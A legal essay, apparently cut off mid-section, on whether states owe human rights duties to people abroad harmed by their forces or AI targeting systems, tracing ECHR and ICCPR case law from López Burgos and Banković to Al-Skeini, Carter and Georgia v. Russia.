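# Do human rights duties follow state AI systems operating beyond national borders?

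## What "within its jurisdiction" means in human rights treaties

In human rights treaties, states promise to treat people in certain ways, for instance not to torture them or kill them arbitrarily. Most of these treaties limit the promise to people within the state's "jurisdiction", which here means the link that must exist between a state and a person before the state owes that person any duties under the treaty. This link is rarely in doubt at home but often is abroad, and courts and expert committees have disagreed about it for decades. The disagreement now matters for artificial intelligence because armed forces, intelligence services and border agencies use AI systems on people in other countries, often without any official being near those people.

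Suppose an operator in one country runs software that sifts phone records and video, and the software flags a man in a second country as a likely member of an armed group. The operator's state has no soldiers in the man's town, and nobody has arrested him. The result may be a missile strike or only a file with his name on it. Does the operator's state owe him human rights duties?

### The treaty clauses

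The answer depends partly on which treaty the state has joined. Article 1 of the European Convention on Human Rights (Council of Europe, 1950) requires states to secure the Convention's rights to "everyone within their jurisdiction" and does not mention territory. The European Court of Human Rights applies the article, and its judgments bind the states in the case.

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), a worldwide treaty of 1966, has narrower wording, at least on its face. In Article 2(1), each state undertakes to respect and ensure the rights of "all individuals within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". The Human Rights Committee, a treaty body made up of experts, monitors the ICCPR. Its views carry weight but are not judgments.

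Two regional instruments, the American Declaration of 1948 and the African Charter of 1981, have no such clause. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights applies the Declaration to, among others, the United States, which has never ratified the later American Convention. The African Commission and the African Court apply the Charter. The effect of omitting the clause is not obvious. Levy and Paoletta explain in *International Law Perspectives Regarding Territorial and Extraterritorial Human Rights Obligations* that Article 29 of the Vienna Convention of 1969, the general treaty about treaties, sets a presumption that a treaty binds each party across its whole territory unless the parties intended otherwise. This presumption leaves open whether a treaty also covers what a state does outside its territory.

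An instrument with no jurisdiction clause would help the man little in practice, even though its text would not require him to prove a link. Wilde (2015) writes in *Human rights beyond borders at the World Court* that the Inter-American Commission treated the American Declaration as if it contained the word "jurisdiction", and gave no reason. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, later did the same with the African Charter. The ICJ was more generous once, in a 2008 order about the convention against racial discrimination, when it reasoned that a treaty with no territorial limit generally appears to apply to a state acting beyond its borders. But jurisdiction remains the usual starting point even where no clause requires it.

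### The word "and" in the Covenant

Read literally, the ICCPR protects a person only if he is both on the state's territory and subject to its jurisdiction, so the man's claim would fail. The Human Rights Committee rejected that reading in an early case, López Burgos v. Uruguay (1981). The UN published the full text as *Delia Saldias de Lopez v. Uruguay* (1984), named after the wife who brought the complaint.

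Sergio López Burgos was a Uruguayan trade-union leader with refugee status in Argentina. His wife alleged that on 13 July 1976, Uruguayan security and intelligence officers kidnapped him in Buenos Aires with help from Argentine paramilitaries. Former detainees said his captors broke his jaw with the butt of a revolver, tortured him for days, and then secretly flew him to Uruguay. The Uruguayan government replied that it had arrested him in October, that it didn't know where he was before then, and that he had broken his jaw playing sports in prison. The Committee did not believe the government's explanation for the broken jaw. It found torture and arbitrary arrest, among other violations, and held Uruguay responsible for what its officers did in Argentina as well as in Uruguay.

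The Committee held that "jurisdiction" refers to the relationship between the individual and the state, wherever the violation happened. It reasoned that it would be "unconscionable" to let a state do in another state's territory what the Covenant forbids it to do in its own.

One member, Christian Tomuschat, agreed with the result but thought the argument too broad. He thought the drafters had written "within its territory" because a state usually cannot guarantee rights in places it does not govern, and had never meant to license deliberate attacks on people abroad. His argument is more careful than the Committee's but also narrower. He gave military occupation as an example of what the drafters meant to leave out, and he described the people protected from attack as the state's own citizens living abroad. That description fits López Burgos but usually not the man whom the software picks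 out. The Committee's own reasoning has no such restriction.

The ICJ interpreted the same sentence of the Covenant in *Legal Consequences of the Construction of a Wall in the OPT*, its 2004 advisory opinion on the barrier Israel was building in the Occupied Palestinian Territory. Israel denied that the Covenant applied there. The judges accepted that the wording could cover either only people who are both on a state's territory and under its jurisdiction, or people who meet either condition. They chose the wider reading, relying on the treaty's purpose, the Committee's consistent practice, and the drafting history, which they read differently from Tomuschat. In their view, the drafters wanted only to stop people who live abroad from making claims against their home state over rights that are the responsibility of the state where they live. So the Covenant could apply in an occupied territory,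 which Tomuschat had counted among the exclusions.

Wilde argues that the opinion mattered because the UN's principal court had now endorsed the position of the Committee, a panel of experts. Not every state has accepted that position. Zwanenburg (2025), in *(Extra)territorial obligations of states*, cites reports in which Israel (2019) and the United States (2021) maintain that the ICCPR applies only on a state's own territory.

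The ICJ concluded that the Covenant covers acts a state does "in the exercise of its jurisdiction outside its own territory", but it did not say in general terms when a state exercises jurisdiction abroad. It hardly needed to in the West Bank, which Israel had occupied for more than 37 years. Even a state that accepts the opinion could therefore still dispute whether the man in the software's results is within its jurisdiction.

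### Three tests for the link

In general international law, jurisdiction is a state's power to make and enforce law, and disputes usually concern whether the state had a right to act. Human rights jurisdiction does not depend on any such right. Uruguay had no authority to arrest anyone in Buenos Aires, but it still had duties to the man its officers seized there. Besson, in *Extraterritoriality in international human rights law*, describes human rights jurisdiction as a relationship between a particular state and a particular person. Everyone has human rights, she argues, but not every state owes the matching duties to everyone at once. Courts and treaty bodies have used three tests to decide which state owes them to whom.

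A state has jurisdiction over a foreign area under its **effective control**. If its army takes a foreign town, stations soldiers there and installs a mayor who follows its orders, the state must secure the full range of treaty rights to everyone in the town, including people its soldiers never meet. To assess control, judges look at the number of troops and how far the local administration depends on the state's military, economic and political support. The area can be small, such as a military base or a prison.

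A state can have jurisdiction abroad through authority and control over a person. If two intelligence officers seize a woman on a foreign street and lock her in a rented flat, their state controls her, even though it does not control the city or even the street. It owes her the rights that bear on her situation, such as freedom from torture and arbitrary detention, but it does not have to provide courts for her neighbours.

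**Impact.** The Human Rights Committee holds that a state also owes duties to people abroad whose right to life its activities affect directly and in a reasonably foreseeable way. For example, if officials open a dam's gates at night without warning, knowing that a village lies downstream just across the border, they can foresee that people will drown, even though they have neither occupied the village nor detained anyone in it. Zwanenburg describes this approach as control over the exercise of rights and says its exact limits remain undefined. The European Court has declined to adopt it in full.

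The man in the opening case fares differently under each test. He fails the area test because the operator's state does not control his town. He meets the person test only if finding him, following him and perhaps killing him from a distance amounts to power over him. The impact test favours him if a missile kills him, since his death is then the direct and intended result. If the state only compiles a file on him, his case is weaker, because the Committee framed the test around the right to life.

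The area and person tests grew out of occupations and kidnappings. Wilde traces the area test to a 1971 ICJ opinion on Namibia, which South Africa was then occupying unlawfully. The judges held that responsibility rests on physical control of a territory, not legal title to it. The person test applies most clearly in cases like López Burgos, where state agents hold someone captive. The Committee also found the Covenant applicable without anyone in custody, when a Uruguayan consulate in Germany confiscated a passport. But occupation and detention were the standard cases, and in both the state has enough practical power to do more than refrain from harm. An occupier can police the streets, for example, and a jailer can call a doctor. That power also partly answers Tomuschat's worry about holding states to promises they cannot keep.

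By comparison, the operator can kill the man with a video feed and a missile, but cannot protect him from a burglar or give him a trial. A test that requires something like government will tend to exclude this kind of power, while a test based only on effects will cover it but may also cover much else.

### Jurisdiction, attribution, violation and forum

Even if the man falls within the state's jurisdiction, someone must still show that the act was attributable to the state, that it broke a rule, and that a court or committee has the power to hear the complaint. Lawyers and sometimes judges confuse these questions, but the ICJ's *Case Concerning Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2005), usually called Congo v. Uganda, illustrates how they differ. Ugandan troops had fought in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo from 1998 and had supported Congolese rebels.

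Attribution is the question of whether conduct counts as the state's own. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 1 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025), prepared by the Court's registry, treats it separately from jurisdiction, under the name "imputability". In Congo v. Uganda, the ICJ attributed everything the Ugandan soldiers did to Uganda, even when they disobeyed orders or exceeded their authority. It did not attribute to Uganda the acts of the Congo Liberation Movement, a rebel group that Uganda had trained and supplied, because it found no proof that Uganda controlled how the group used the help. By the same logic, an officer who acts on a faulty software recommendation still acts for the state. A state that merely gives targeting software to an armed group abroad would be harder to hold responsible for what the group does with it.

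Whether a state broke a rule depends on what kind of duty it had. The *duty to respect* requires the state not to violate rights through its own acts. The *duty to protect* requires it to take steps against harm that others cause. The ICJ found that Uganda was an occupying power in Ituri, a Congolese district where the Ugandan commander had created a new province and appointed its governor. Uganda therefore had both duties there. It was responsible for killings and torture by its own soldiers, and for its lack of vigilance in preventing abuses by others, including rebels whose acts were not attributable to it.

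By contrast, the ICJ found no proof that Uganda was an occupier in the city of Kisangani, where Ugandan and Rwandan forces fought each other and, according to a UN mission, more than 760 civilians died. Yet it included the shelling there in the findings on which it held Uganda in breach of several treaties, including the ICCPR's guarantee of the right to life. The judges did not say which acts breached which treaty, or explain what link brought people under shellfire within Uganda's jurisdiction. The judgment therefore offers some support for the view that the duty to respect should follow a state's weapons wherever they land, but it is not clear authority for it.

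States also have a *duty to investigate* deaths and allegations of serious abuse effectively. The Committee told Uruguay that it should have investigated the torture claims instead of just denying them. This duty can exist even where the killing itself falls outside the state's jurisdiction. In *Storimans-Verhulst and Others v. Russia* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia lacked jurisdiction during the five days of fighting in which a photojournalist died, but still held it in breach for failing to investigate his death.

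In wartime, whether a state has violated human rights also depends on international humanitarian law, which governs how parties fight, including whom and what they may attack. Before the ICJ issued its Wall opinion, Israel argued that only humanitarian law applies in armed conflict, and that human rights treaties protect citizens from their own government in peacetime. The court disagreed, finding that human rights protection continues in war except where a treaty lets a state suspend particular rights in an emergency. The ICCPR does not allow states to suspend the right to life. Some matters fall under only humanitarian law or only human rights law, and others fall under both.

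The ICJ has held that the Covenant's ban on *arbitrary* deprivation of life applies in hostilities, but that humanitarian law determines what is arbitrary there. If the man the software picked out was a fighter and the attack complied with humanitarian law, his killing would not be arbitrary merely because he had no trial. If he was a shopkeeper the software mistook for a fighter, the state would have to answer under the rules on verifying targets and taking precautions. The existence of a war does not show in either case that he was outside the state's jurisdiction.

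Victims also need a forum that can hear their claims. The ICJ hears disputes only between states, and only where both have accepted its authority, so the Congolese government could sue Uganda, as it did in 1999, but the families in Kisangani could not. Ventura's *Introductory Note to Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* records that the ICJ set the reparations in 2022 at US$325 million, in five yearly instalments, with the last due on 1 September 2026. Individuals can complain to the Human Rights Committee, but only against a state that has accepted a separate agreement, the Optional Protocol. The Protocol took effect for Uruguay less than four months before the kidnapping in Buenos Aires. The United States has never joined it. A man whom American software picks out abroad may therefore have rights under the Covenant, in the Committee's view, but no way to bring his case before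 the Committee.

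## The bombing of Belgrade television and the deaths of civilians in Basra

Shortly after 2 a.m. on 23 April 1999, a missile from a NATO aircraft hit a building of Radio Televizije Srbije, the Serbian broadcaster, in Belgrade. Two of the building's four floors collapsed, 16 people died and another 16 were seriously injured. NATO had been bombing the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia for a month over the conflict in Kosovo, and the station was one of 24 targets it hit that night.

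Six people brought a case in the European Court of Human Rights against the 17 NATO members that had joined the European Convention. The United States and Canada had not joined it, and neither had Yugoslavia. Vlastimir and Borka Banković had lost their daughter Ksenija, two other applicants had lost sons, another had lost her husband, and Dragan Suković had been injured.

In *Banković and Others v. Belgium and Others* (2001), the European Court of Human Rights unanimously refused to examine the complaint because the victims had not been within the jurisdiction of any of the 17 states. It therefore never decided whether the station was a lawful target, or whether the strike was the act of the member states or, as France argued, of NATO alone. The missile was the only real connection between the victims and those states, so the Court had to decide whether a missile strike was enough to bring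 its victims within a state's jurisdiction.

### The Court's reasons in Banković

The applicants argued that a state's duties abroad should depend on how much control it has. Turkey had to secure every Convention right in northern Cyprus because its army controlled the territory, but a state that fires a missile would answer only for the rights within its control at that moment, above all the right to life. The governments called this a "cause-and-effect" theory. They argued that jurisdiction meant legal authority, real or claimed, over a person, usually within an ongoing relationship. Under that definition, a state would have jurisdiction when it arrests someone abroad but not when it launches an air strike.

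The Court started from the ordinary meaning of "jurisdiction" in international law, which it considered essentially territorial. A state normally may not exercise power on another state's territory without consent, so the Court treated jurisdiction abroad as an exception that needs special justification. It found support in the drafting history. An early draft of the Convention protected people "residing within" a state's territory, and the drafters changed this to "within their jurisdiction" to include people who were present but not legal residents. The Court also noted that states had taken part in military missions in the Gulf, Bosnia and Yugoslavia without filing a derogation, the notice by which a state suspends some Convention rights in a war or emergency. It inferred that none of them thought the Convention applied to those missions.

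The drafting history is reasonable evidence that the drafters were thinking about territory. But the exchange concerned residents and visitors, so it is little evidence of how they would have viewed an air force operating abroad. The lack of derogations is also ambiguous, since a government that hopes to avoid scrutiny has little reason to file one. The argument from general international law seems weakest, because it concerns when a state *may* act abroad, and the Court had already held in the northern Cyprus cases that Turkey's duties did not depend on whether its military action was lawful.

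The Court then considered the applicants' argument about cause and effect, which it thought amounted to saying that anyone harmed by a state's act, anywhere in the world, falls within that state's jurisdiction. That would make the words "within their jurisdiction" superfluous. It would also merge the question of whether someone is within a state's jurisdiction with the question of whether their rights were violated, and the Court wanted to keep the two separate. The Court added that if the drafters had wanted such a wide duty, they could have copied the Geneva Conventions of 1949, which states must respect "in all circumstances".

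This claim was broader than the applicants'. They had distinguished their case, a deliberate attack that they said each government had approved, from accidents and the acts of rogue soldiers. A rule confined to deliberate physical force would still exclude people abroad who lose their jobs because of a tariff, so the words of Article 1 would still limit who is protected. The Court had some reason to worry, though, because the applicants' own formula, rights "within their control in the situation", could describe almost any harm a state causes. The rule that an effect abroad is not enough has lasted. Howarth (2026), in *When a nationality decision is beyond the Convention's reach*, reports that the English Court of Appeal applied it to a woman in the United Arab Emirates who was challenging British nationality law.

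The Court also rejected the sliding scale. Article 1 obliges states to secure "the rights and freedoms defined in Section I". The Court held that this obligation cannot be "divided and tailored" to fit a particular act abroad, so a state owes a person either all of those rights or none of them.

That reading has some support in the text, but it produces odd results. An army that occupies a city has to provide fair trials there, while an air force that can only kill people in the city has no duty under the Convention not to kill them. The reading also fits badly with exceptions the Court accepted in the same decision. One covered the acts of consuls abroad, but a consul who handles someone's passport cannot secure that person a fair trial or free elections. Another covered states that exercise "all or some" of the public powers of a foreign government, and a state with only some of those powers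 may also be unable to secure every Convention right.

The applicants had other arguments, all of which failed:

- They compared their case with *Soering*, in which the Court had held that a state may be responsible for extraditing someone to face ill-treatment elsewhere. The decision to attack, they said, had likewise been made at home. The Court replied that in extradition cases the person is on the state's territory when the state acts. So it did not help the applicants that ministers or commanders had made their decisions inside Convention states.
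- They argued that NATO controlled the airspace over Belgrade almost as completely as Turkey controlled northern Cyprus, and that precision weapons had made the difference between air attacks and ground troops unrealistic. The Court treated the airspace argument as the main argument in another form and did not discuss precision weapons.
- They warned of a gap in human rights protection. The Court answered that the Convention was essentially a regional treaty for the "legal space" of its member states, and that Yugoslavia was outside it. People in northern Cyprus would have lost protection they previously had, whereas people in Belgrade had none to lose.

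Under the last answer, a victim's protection depends on whether the victim's own government joined the treaty, even though the disputed duty belongs to the state that fired the missile. Scovazzi, in *Admissibility of the Application by Vlastimir and Borka Banković*, counts the decision among the few in which the Court restricted Convention rights "without an acceptable explanation". That is a little harsh, since the Court gave several explanations, though they do not fit together well.

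The Court was also not persuaded by the Human Rights Committee's practice under the ICCPR. It said the drafters of the Covenant had deliberately confined the treaty to a state's territory. Less than three years later, in the Wall opinion, the ICJ drew the opposite conclusion from the drafting history.

### Northern Iraq, the Iranian border and Cyprus

The Court soon began to depart from Banković without saying so. Mr Justice Leggatt traced the change in *Al-Saadoon & Ors v Secretary of State for Defence* (2015), an English High Court ruling on claims against British forces in Iraq.

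In *Issa v. Turkey* (2004), families alleged that Turkish soldiers had seized and killed their relatives in northern Iraq. The judges did not find this proved. But they said that if it had been, the dead would have been within Turkey's jurisdiction, because the Convention cannot allow a state to commit violations on another state's territory that it could not commit on its own. The Human Rights Committee had reasoned similarly about Uruguay's kidnapping in Buenos Aires. Iraq, like Yugoslavia in *Banković*, was outside the Convention's legal space. However, the statement about jurisdiction did not decide the case, and it came from a section of the Court, whereas the larger Grand Chamber had decided *Banković*.

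The facts of *Pad v. Turkey* (2007) were closer to an air strike. Gunfire from a Turkish helicopter killed several Iranians near the border. Their families said they had died in Iran, while Turkey said they had crossed illegally into Turkey and accepted that it had jurisdiction over them. The Court appeared to think that the location did not matter, because a state can have authority over people in another state's territory through its agents. Leggatt gave the case no real weight because Turkey had conceded jurisdiction, so the Court did not have to decide the point. He was probably right, although it is striking that the Court could describe gunfire from the air as an exercise of authority over people only six years after *Banković*.

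Two cases from Cyprus gave the idea firmer support. In *Isaak v. Turkey*, a mob that included Turkish-Cypriot police officers beat a demonstrator to death in the UN buffer zone, which Turkey did not control. The Court held that he had been under Turkey's authority or effective control through its agents, even though nobody had detained him. At another demonstration after his funeral, Turkish-Cypriot soldiers fired on the crowd and seriously wounded Ms Andreou, who was standing in Greek-Cypriot territory. The Court found that she too was within Turkey's jurisdiction, because the soldiers had fired from close range and directly caused her injuries. This reasoning is almost the cause-and-effect theory, but limited by distance. Because Cyprus is a party to the Convention, neither case required the Court to explain whether the "legal space" limit still applied.

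### Six deaths in Basra

The Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights returned to the subject in *Al-Skeini and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2011). The six applicants were Iraqis who had each lost a relative in Basra after the invasion of 2003, when Britain was an occupying power there. British patrols had allegedly shot several of the dead. The UK Human Rights Blog (2011) describes three of the deaths. One applicant's wife was fatally wounded during a firefight between a British patrol and gunmen. Another's son drowned after soldiers allegedly beat him and forced him into a river. British troops seized the third, Baha Mousa, at the hotel where he worked and took him to a military base, where they beat him and he died of asphyxiation. In March 2004 the defence secretary decided against independent inquiries into the applicants' cases.

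The English courts, following Banković, held that only Baha Mousa had been within British jurisdiction, because he had died in custody on a British base. The other deaths could fall within it only if Britain had effective control of Basra, and the judges thought it did not. Lord Justice Brooke called the idea that Britain could secure every Convention right to everyone in the city "utterly unreal", and Lord Justice Sedley said that British troops were "holding a fragile line against anarchy". Both descriptions seem fair. But under the all-or-nothing rule, because British soldiers could not guarantee every Convention right in Basra, the families of people they shot in the street could not invoke even the right to life.

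The Grand Chamber disagreed about the result. It repeated that jurisdiction is primarily territorial and that exceptions require exceptional circumstances, and then restated the exceptions. Effective control of an area remained one of them. A state can also have jurisdiction over individuals abroad through the authority and control of its agents, in three situations:

- diplomats or consuls exercise authority and control over someone;
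- the state exercises public powers that normally belong to the local government, with that government's consent, invitation or acquiescence;
- state agents use force that brings a person under their control.

The Court's four examples of the use of force all involved custody. They were the alleged seizures in *Issa*, a man whom Turkish officials took from Kenyan officials in Kenya, detainees in British-run prisons in Iraq, and the crew of a ship that the French navy intercepted at sea. The Court said the decisive element was "physical power and control over the person in question".

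The Court also accepted that Convention rights can be "divided and tailored", which it had rejected in Banković in 2001. A state that controls an individual must secure the rights relevant to that individual's situation. The Court added that its remarks about the Convention's legal space had never meant that jurisdiction stops at the borders of member states. Leggatt found it disappointing that the Court did not admit it was departing from Banković, and the omission later made it hard to tell how much of that decision still applied.

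The new principles led to a surprisingly narrow finding on Basra. The Court said that Britain had assumed a public power, responsibility for security in south-east Iraq, and that its soldiers therefore had authority and control over people who died in the course of their security operations. It did not base jurisdiction on the shootings themselves. All six deaths fell within British jurisdiction, and Britain had breached its duty to investigate five of them. The exception was the death of Baha Mousa, into which Britain had by then set up a public inquiry.

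The reasoning fits the Court's own list imperfectly. Public powers were supposed to rest on the local government's consent, but during the occupation there was no Iraqi government to give it. Leggatt inferred that jurisdiction depends on what a state actually does, regardless of its legal title, as it does with control over an area. The woman in the firefight is also hard to fit within the list. According to the UK Human Rights Blog (2012), she was sitting at her dinner table when a stray bullet entered her home, and nobody knew which side had fired it. She could hardly have been under the physical control of soldiers who may not have shot her, but she came within British jurisdiction because Britain was policing her city.

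The same blog compared her with British soldiers in Iraq, whom the Court of Appeal had just held to be outside British jurisdiction although they could face a court martial for disobeying orders. The UK Supreme Court removed that contrast in 2013, when it held in *Smith v Ministry of Defence* that British troops serving abroad are within the UK's jurisdiction. Lord Hope explained that the word "exceptional" in *Al-Skeini* does not set an especially high threshold and means only that jurisdiction abroad, unlike jurisdiction at home, has to be proved.

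*Jaloud v. the Netherlands* (2014) addressed how formal a state's public powers abroad had to be for it to have jurisdiction. On 21 April 2004, Dutch soldiers at a vehicle checkpoint in south-east Iraq shot Mr Jaloud, an Iraqi civilian, who died. The Netherlands argued that it was not an occupying power, had assumed no governmental powers, and was operating in an area under a British commander. The Grand Chamber held that occupying-power status was not decisive. It found that Mr Jaloud was within Dutch jurisdiction because Dutch troops had taken responsibility for security in the area, remained under full Dutch command, and asserted the Netherlands' authority and control over everyone passing through the checkpoint.

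However, control is easier to establish at a checkpoint than in an air strike. Soldiers at a checkpoint can stop a driver, question him or turn him back before anyone shoots, and the Court could treat that power as control without asking whether the shots themselves created control.

### Is shooting someone control over them?

By 2015 hundreds of Iraqis had asked the English courts to order investigations into alleged abuses by British forces, and their lawyers expected at least 1,230 such claims by the end of March. The government accepted that anyone in British custody had been within British jurisdiction, but denied that soldiers bring people within it merely by shooting at them. Leggatt had to decide this disputed point on the assumed facts of several test cases.

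In one of them, Atheer Kareem Khalaf was queuing for rationed petrol in Basra on 29 April 2003, two days before the formal end of major combat. A soldier ordered him to reverse. His open car door knocked down another soldier, who got up, shot Khalaf in the stomach, dragged him out of the car and beat his head against the pavement. Khalaf later died of his wounds. On the government's argument, Khalaf might have had no Convention rights when the soldier shot him but would have had them during the beating, because the soldier was then holding him.

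Leggatt found this distinction unacceptable. He ruled that Khalaf was within British jurisdiction on two grounds, first because the soldiers were exercising a public power by policing a petrol station, and second because they had used physical force on him. He reached the same conclusion about four men whom British troops shot after the occupation had formally ended. The public-powers ground would have been enough for all five, but he also answered the broader question.

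He wrote that killing someone by force is "the ultimate exercise of physical control over another human being". If soldiers who arrest a man and then shoot him must respect his right to life, he saw no principled reason to exempt soldiers who shoot him without an arrest. In his view, custody affects only which duties the state owes. A jailer may have to take active steps to protect a prisoner's life, while a soldier firing across a street normally has only the duty not to kill unlawfully. This distinction depends on Al-Skeini's acceptance that rights can be tailored, which Banković's all-or-nothing rule did not allow.

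The government objected that this would revive the cause-and-effect theory, and that bombing would then also establish jurisdiction. Leggatt accepted that it would. He thought the part of Banković about people killed by bombs was no longer good law after Al-Skeini, although he doubted that all 17 states had jurisdiction merely because they belonged to NATO and NATO had decided to attack. He did not accept that every harmful effect would establish jurisdiction. In his view, the state must use coercive physical force on a person, so destroying the property of someone abroad would not be enough by itself.

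That limit answers much of the Court's concern in Banković, but its scope is not entirely clear. Elsewhere Leggatt says that a state must respect Convention rights "whenever and wherever" it uses physical force. A missile that destroys an empty house is physical force, yet the family who lived there but were out at the time would apparently be outside the state's jurisdiction. One can defend this result by saying that control over a person requires force against the person's body, but that makes the test narrower than his general principle suggests.

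The government's other objections were about duration, breach and military practice. It argued that a momentary use of force differs from detention, citing a 2012 judgment in which the European Court had described Banković as a case about an "instantaneous extra-territorial act". Leggatt replied that it would be irrational for brief, lethal force to count for less than slightly longer and much milder restraint. He also rejected the objection that he was confusing jurisdiction with breach, since a killing within a state's jurisdiction may still be lawful. He expected courts to give soldiers wide latitude and to find no violation of the right to life in armed conflict if the killing complied with humanitarian law. He acknowledged that his approach could bring a flood of claims after any major intervention, but observed that most of the existing claims came from former detainees, and the government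 had already conceded their right to sue.

In September 2016 the Court of Appeal unanimously reversed Leggatt on whether force alone is enough to establish jurisdiction. Just Security's *The UK's Al-Saadoon Case* quotes the leading passages. Lord Justice Lloyd Jones called Leggatt's judgment "powerful" and admitted that the principle might now prove impossible to limit. But he thought the Grand Chamber had tried to limit it in Al-Skeini. He reasoned that a principle as broad as Leggatt's would have needed a particularly clear statement, which Al-Skeini did not include.

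He reasoned from the European Court's own decisions. All its examples of physical power and control were cases of detention, and it had passed over Isaak, which would have supported a wider rule. In Al-Skeini and Jaloud it had examined public powers at length, although it could have reached the same result much more directly by treating shooting as control. He concluded that the Court required an "element of control of the individual prior to the use of lethal force", and that only the European Court should decide whether the logic of Al-Skeini went further.

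The Court of Appeal put little weight on Banković. It refused to infer from scattered references in footnotes that the Grand Chamber still considered bombing outside the Convention. It also agreed with Leggatt that awkward consequences for the armed forces were no legitimate reason to disregard the European Court's case law. Evans (2017), in *Keeping it in Bounds*, defends the result on both grounds that the judges declined to use, arguing that it is faithful to Banković and spares British troops a burden that other countries' forces do not carry. Her better argument is that the European Court can still widen an English court's overly narrow reading of the Convention for every member state at once, whereas too broad a reading by an English court binds Britain alone.

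Leggatt's argument is stronger in principle, and the Court of Appeal came close to saying so, but its own reading of what the European Court had decided by 2016 is more convincing. The Court of Appeal's test is hard to apply, and Lloyd Jones conceded that it would produce "fine and sometimes tenuous distinctions". A driver at a checkpoint seems to be under enough control before the shots. So does a man with a gun to his head, who the government's lawyers conceded might count as detained. A man whom a sniper has kept in his sights for an hour is harder to classify, because he may be unable to escape but nobody has stopped him from walking down the street.

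The difference between the two rulings mattered outside Iraq. In September 2015, between the two judgments, there were reports that Royal Air Force drones had killed two British citizens in Syria, and Scott (2015), in *A Clash of Rights*, considered what Leggatt's ruling might mean for such strikes. On Leggatt's test, the missile would have brought the men within British jurisdiction, and the remaining dispute would have been whether the killings were lawful. On the Court of Appeal's test, the men would probably have been outside British jurisdiction, since British forces had neither detained them nor taken over policing where they died. Evans noted in 2017 that the claimants in the Iraq case had still not appealed to the Supreme Court. The European Court had to address the issue in other cases, about Russian attacks on Georgia and Ukraine.

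## Russian attacks on Georgia and Ukraine

On the night of 7 to 8 August 2008, Georgian artillery attacked Tskhinvali, the administrative capital of South Ossetia, a breakaway region of Georgia. Russia sent in ground troops, aircraft and ships of its Black Sea fleet, and the Georgian army withdrew from the Tskhinvali area and then from the district of Gori, in undisputed Georgian territory. The two countries agreed a ceasefire on 12 August. An EU fact-finding mission estimated that about 850 people had died and far more than 100,000 civilians had fled.

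Georgia applied to the European Court of Human Rights on 11 August, before the fighting had stopped. The Grand Chamber delivered its judgment, *Case of Georgia v. Russia (II)* (2021), more than twelve years later. Both countries had joined the European Convention, so the victims were inside its "legal space", unlike the people in Belgrade. The Court therefore faced the question of whether a state has jurisdiction over people abroad simply because it bombs or shells them, which the English Court of Appeal had left to it.

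### The "context of chaos"

The Court held by 11 votes to 6 that Russia did not have jurisdiction over events during the five days of fighting, according to its press release, *Judgment in the case concerning the armed conflict* (2021). It held by 16 votes to 1 that Russia did have jurisdiction over events after the ceasefire.

The Court took the area test first and reasoned that while two armies are fighting over a place, neither controls it. That seems right, but Russia might still have had authority and control over the victims as individuals. In earlier decisions on Cyprus and the Iranian border, the Court had found that people came within Turkey's jurisdiction although nobody had detained them. It distinguished those cases as "isolated and specific acts involving an element of proximity", whereas in Georgia Russia had bombed and shelled to defeat an army and seize territory. The Court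 concluded that when armies fight for an area "in a context of chaos", a state has no control over individuals there either.

The Court's inference from a lack of control over land to a lack of control over people is weak. An army that does not control a town may still decide whether to hit a particular apartment block. "Chaos" describes a street battle well, but not an air raid on a place with no enemy troops nearby, and the Court did not distinguish between the two. It had earlier selected Gori and three villages as "representative incidents" and questioned both governments about them, yet it ruled on the five days as a whole.

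The Court openly cited practical reasons, including the many alleged victims and disputed incidents, the huge volume of evidence, the difficulty of establishing the facts, and the fact that international humanitarian law already governed most of what happened. It said that member states would have to provide the legal basis if they wanted it to judge acts of war abroad. These reasons explain why judges might prefer not to hear such cases, but they do not show that Russia lacked power over the people it shelled.

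Seven partly dissenting opinions, about 75 pages in total, follow the judgment. One of their arguments concerns derogations. As in *Banković*, the majority had noted that states did not file derogations for wars abroad, and inferred that they did not think they had jurisdiction there. But Article 15 of the Convention, which governs derogations, allows an exception to the right to life for deaths from "lawful acts of war". Nakashidze (2025), in *Not Afraid of International Humanitarian Law Anymore*, cites Judges Yudkivska, Pinto de Albuquerque and Chanturia for the view that a derogation allows humanitarian law to apply. If they are right, the Convention already contained at least part of the legal basis that the majority thought was missing. The Just Security commentary *Georgia v. Russia* complained that the judgment had added to the confusion in already troubled case law.

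The ruling also required Russia to investigate deaths that occurred during the five days, although it had owed the victims no duty under the Convention not to kill them.

### A poisoning in London

Eight months later, a smaller panel of the Court decided *Case of Carter v. Russia* (2021). Alexander Litvinenko, a former officer of the Russian security services, had received asylum in Britain and died of radiation poisoning in London in 2006. According to the American Society of International Law (ASIL), a British inquiry concluded in 2016 that two men, Lugovoy and Kovtun, had poisoned him.

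The Court found that the two men had acted as agents of Russia and that Litvinenko had been within Russian jurisdiction. By poisoning him, they had exercised "physical power and control" over his life "in a situation of proximate targeting". The judges took the idea of physical power from *Al-Skeini*, in a passage quoted in Doughty Street Chambers' *The long reach of the ECHR*. In *Al-Skeini*, the Court had illustrated the idea only with cases of custody, but nobody had detained Litvinenko. *Carter* is also hard to reconcile with the English Court of Appeal's earlier requirement that a state have some control over a person *before* using lethal force. Finnerty (2021) called the judgment a revolution in the Court's approach to acts abroad.

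By the end of 2021, a state's duty to respect the right to life covered a man its agents poisoned in a foreign city, but not people it killed by shelling a foreign city. There is some logic to this, because a poisoner chooses his victim and gets close to him, whereas an artillery crew may not know who is in the building. But it also gives fewer duties to an attacker who takes less care over whom he kills. The Czech Republic, Lithuania and Poland later told the Court that it would be paradoxical to find jurisdiction over one death and not over thousands.

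### The arguments about Ukraine

They were intervening in the *Case of Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (2025), which combined complaints that Ukraine had brought since 2014 with a Dutch complaint about the downing of Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17. The Court held a hearing on admissibility on 26 January 2022, and less than a month later Russia invaded the rest of Ukraine. The Council of Europe expelled Russia, which ceased to be a party to the Convention on 16 September 2022 and took no part in the final stage of the case. Twenty-six other governments intervened.

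The Court readily found that Russia had jurisdiction in the territory it held. It had already ruled that Russia had effective control of the separatist areas in eastern Ukraine from 11 May 2014, and it now ruled the same for the places that Russian troops captured in 2022. The disputed complaints came from towns that Russia bombarded while Ukraine still held them.

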